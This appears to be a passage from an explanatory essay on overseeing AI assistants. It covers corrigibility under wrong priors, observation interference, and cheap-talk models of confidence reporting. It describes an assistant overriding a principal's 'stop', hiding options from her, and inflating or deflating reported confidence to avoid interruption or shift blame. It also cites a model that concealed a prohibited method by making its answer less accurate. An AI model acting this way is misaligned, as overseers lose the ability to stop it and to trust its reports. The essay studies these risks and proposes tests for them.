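Carey notes that a wrong prior, the belief a system starts with, causes the same trouble. The shared folder shows how. Suppose the evidence justifies a probability of 0.7 that the principal wants the drafts deleted, but the assistant starts at 0.999. It also assumes that people press "stop" by mistake 1% of the time, and fail to press it when they should 1% of the time. The principal presses "stop":

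| Belief before "stop" | Belief after "stop" | Expected payoff of deleting anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.02 | −39 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 | +5.5 |

Stopping is worth 0, so the assistant that started at 0.999 calculates that it should override her. If it reported "91% sure you want this" as it did so, the report would be true. In the discussion below Freedman and Gleave's post, Gleave gives a milder example, in which a system convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream may treat a request for chocolate as evidence that the person is biased against admitting it.

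The report is still useful here, because an overseer who sees "99.9%" after a single ambiguous sentence has reason to think something is wrong with the assistant and can turn to a control that doesn't need its agreement. Carey calculates that if the system were hard-coded to obey the shutdown order, the human could earn 0.9 on average: 1 in the 90% of cases where the system works, and 0 in the rest, where the human shuts it down. With such a control, designers also have to get only one small module right, instead of the system's whole model of what people want. However, the loss returns if the system can find a way around the switch. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* takes this separation further, with a design that scores deference, keeping the switch available, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself separately, and ranks them by strict priority. Nayebi proves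 that such an agent defers in a single round of Garber and colleagues' game. It defers because its designers ranked deference first, so it doesn't need the right degree of doubt about what the human wants.

### Information the assistant keeps back

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove that an assistant that fully shares a person's aims may still do best by limiting or distorting what she sees. They find three reasons for this:

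- **To pass on what it knows.** A person asks for a list of available versions of a software package. The assistant can see which ones will clash with her other software but has no way to tell her, so it hides them from the list.
- **To learn what she wants.** A person has to choose between two machines that are alike in the respect she cares about most. The assistant makes one of them look different, watches which she picks, and uses the answer when it chooses for her later.
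- **To make her choice easier.** A person has to choose between two settings for a command. The full manual explains exactly how much better one of them is, while a summary only names the better one. The assistant shows the summary.

The third reason applies to people who make more mistakes when the options are close in value. In the example, the worse setting is worth 0 and the better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. Emmons and colleagues assume that a person picks each option with a probability proportional to e raised to its expected value. With the manual, she picks the better setting 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% when it is worth 7, for an average of 3.86. With the summary, she knows only that the better setting is worth 4 on average, so she picks it 98% of the time, for an average of 3.93. The gain is small, and it depends on a model of human error that Emmons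 and colleagues did not test on people.

If the assistant can send any message freely, it can name the clashing versions and no longer needs to hide them. If the person can also state her preferences, the assistant has no need to disguise a machine. Neither channel removes the third reason. Emmons and colleagues add that real messages take time to read and that people sometimes misunderstand them, so all three reasons may still apply in practice.

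They also simulated a choice among five products. The person saw part of each product's value, and the assistant saw another part. When the assistant knew nothing she didn't, hiding products only lowered the payoff. The more it knew, the more products it should hide. When she chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four of the five, which amounts to choosing for her.

In the shared folder example, the assistant would be doing the same if it left the private folder off its list of options because it considered that a poor choice. A principal who knows how the assistant filters the list can work out what a missing option means. Otherwise, she may assume the list is complete, as she might with any list of goals. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could make clear when they filter information and let users override the filtering.

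More information can also do harm when a person misjudges what the assistant's behavior implies. Garber and colleagues prove that telling a person more about her situation sometimes lowers the shared payoff if she decides as if the assistant weren't there, and so concludes nothing from its waiting for her.

A misunderstanding can also affect what the assistant learns. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) cite an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as if it were grasping it, so people approved and the robot learned the wrong behaviour. Similarly, a principal who approves a "clean-up" because she thinks it means archiving may teach the assistant that she likes deletion. Lang and Forré propose modelling what the person believes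 happened and treating her approval as approval of that. The assistant would then learn that she likes archiving, if it had guessed her misunderstanding correctly.

### When the sender gains by exaggerating

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that are free to send and that the reader cannot verify. Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 how much such messages can convey when the sender and the reader want somewhat different things. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, set out the standard case. The sender knows a number ω, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the reader chooses a response a. Their payoffs are

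reader: −(a − ω)²  sender: −(a − ω − b)²

so the reader wants to match the number and the sender wants a response that is higher by b. For an assistant, ω could be the probability that its plan matches the principal's wish, a the overseer's trust in the plan, and b the extra trust that would spare the assistant an interruption.

If the overseer took exact figures at face value, the assistant would gain by adding b to every one of them, so exact figures can't be credible. What can survive is a choice among a few intervals, such as "low" and "high", each 4b longer than the one below it. The largest possible number of intervals is

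N = −½ + ½ √(1 + 2/b), rounded up

This gives seven intervals when b is 0.01 and two when b is 0.12. When b is 0.25 or more, there is only one interval, so the message conveys no information.

A sender that wants more trust than it deserves is least precise about high probabilities, because the intervals get longer towards the top. Even when b is only 0.01, the top interval runs from 0.74 to 1. The overseer of the shared folder, who should approve deletion only above 0.96, could not tell 0.75 from 0.99. If the assistant wanted slightly less trust than it deserved, the intervals would be reversed, and the top two would run from 0.91 to 0.98 and from 0.98 to 1. That would be precise enough for nearly every decision about the drafts. The exact figures depend on the model's simple payoffs, but they suggest that a slight tendency to exaggerate confidence is more dangerous than an equal tendency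 to exaggerate doubt.

Training could produce either tendency without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer's scoring counts each interruption as a loss of 4, although the principal loses only 2. The assistant then scores better by deleting than by asking whenever the probability is above 0.92, while the principal would prefer to be asked at any probability up to 0.96. At 0.94, the assistant would score higher if the overseer believed the probability was 0.97.

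Now suppose the scoring penalises the assistant for its own mistakes but not for those the principal approved. An assistant that is 99% sure gains by reporting 80%, because the principal then has to approve the deletion and takes the blame if it is wrong. She loses 1.5 on average by answering an unnecessary question.

### What current models do

Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in the sender's position. They told each model the true number, its bias b and the payoffs, and collected 39,569 messages. The models mostly stated the true number plus b, without giving vague intervals or disguising their bias. When b was 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The results were almost the same whether the models were told to maximise their own payoff or to be honest.

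A reader who knows b can subtract it and recover the truth. The overseer of a real assistant doesn't know b, and if b were 0.03, would take a true value of 0.94 to be 0.97. The models could also have been more strategic than they were. When the researchers told them how many intervals the theory predicts, those designed for step-by-step reasoning stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model. The bias came from the instructions in every case, so the experiment does not show that models have such a bias of their own.

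Many models overstate their confidence, but that alone doesn't reveal a motive. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy in the models it tested. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that four families of open models were more confident in their fabrications than in their correct answers. Poor calibration would explain both results, and the newer models that Meyer and colleagues tested on trivia did much better. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) comes slightly closer to evidence of a motive. Models first answered a question and then decided whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Their stated confidence was more closely tied to that decision than to whether they were right. From such a figure, an overseer would learn that the assistant is ready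 to delete the drafts, but less about whether it should. Even this doesn't establish a motive, because an assistant can be ready to act without wanting to avoid interruption.

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether a model overstates its confidence to avoid an interruption. None of these works tests whether a model exaggerates its doubt to shift blame. The nearest case is in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, from April 2026. An early version of the model accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, then reasoned that its submitted answer should not be too accurate. The model was hiding how much it knew to conceal a broken rule rather than to make someone else responsible, and the question did not concern anyone's wishes. Anthropic found such cover-ups very rare in early versions and saw no clear case in the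 final one.

To test directly whether a model adjusts its reported confidence to avoid interruption, researchers could give it the same ambiguous request under two rules. One rule would halt the task if the model reported confidence below 90%, and the other would attach no consequences to the report. Higher reported confidence under the first rule would show that the model was making this adjustment. To test for blame-shifting, researchers could vary whether the instructions hold the model or the user who approved its actions responsible for mistakes.

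Until someone runs such tests, an overseer has to allow for both kinds of exaggeration. Meyer and colleagues warn that displaying a confidence level can falsely reassure people, and recommend using it to decide what to check. That works well against honest mistakes. But an assistant that had learned to avoid checks would report high confidence, so the overseer should also check a random sample of the most confident cases.
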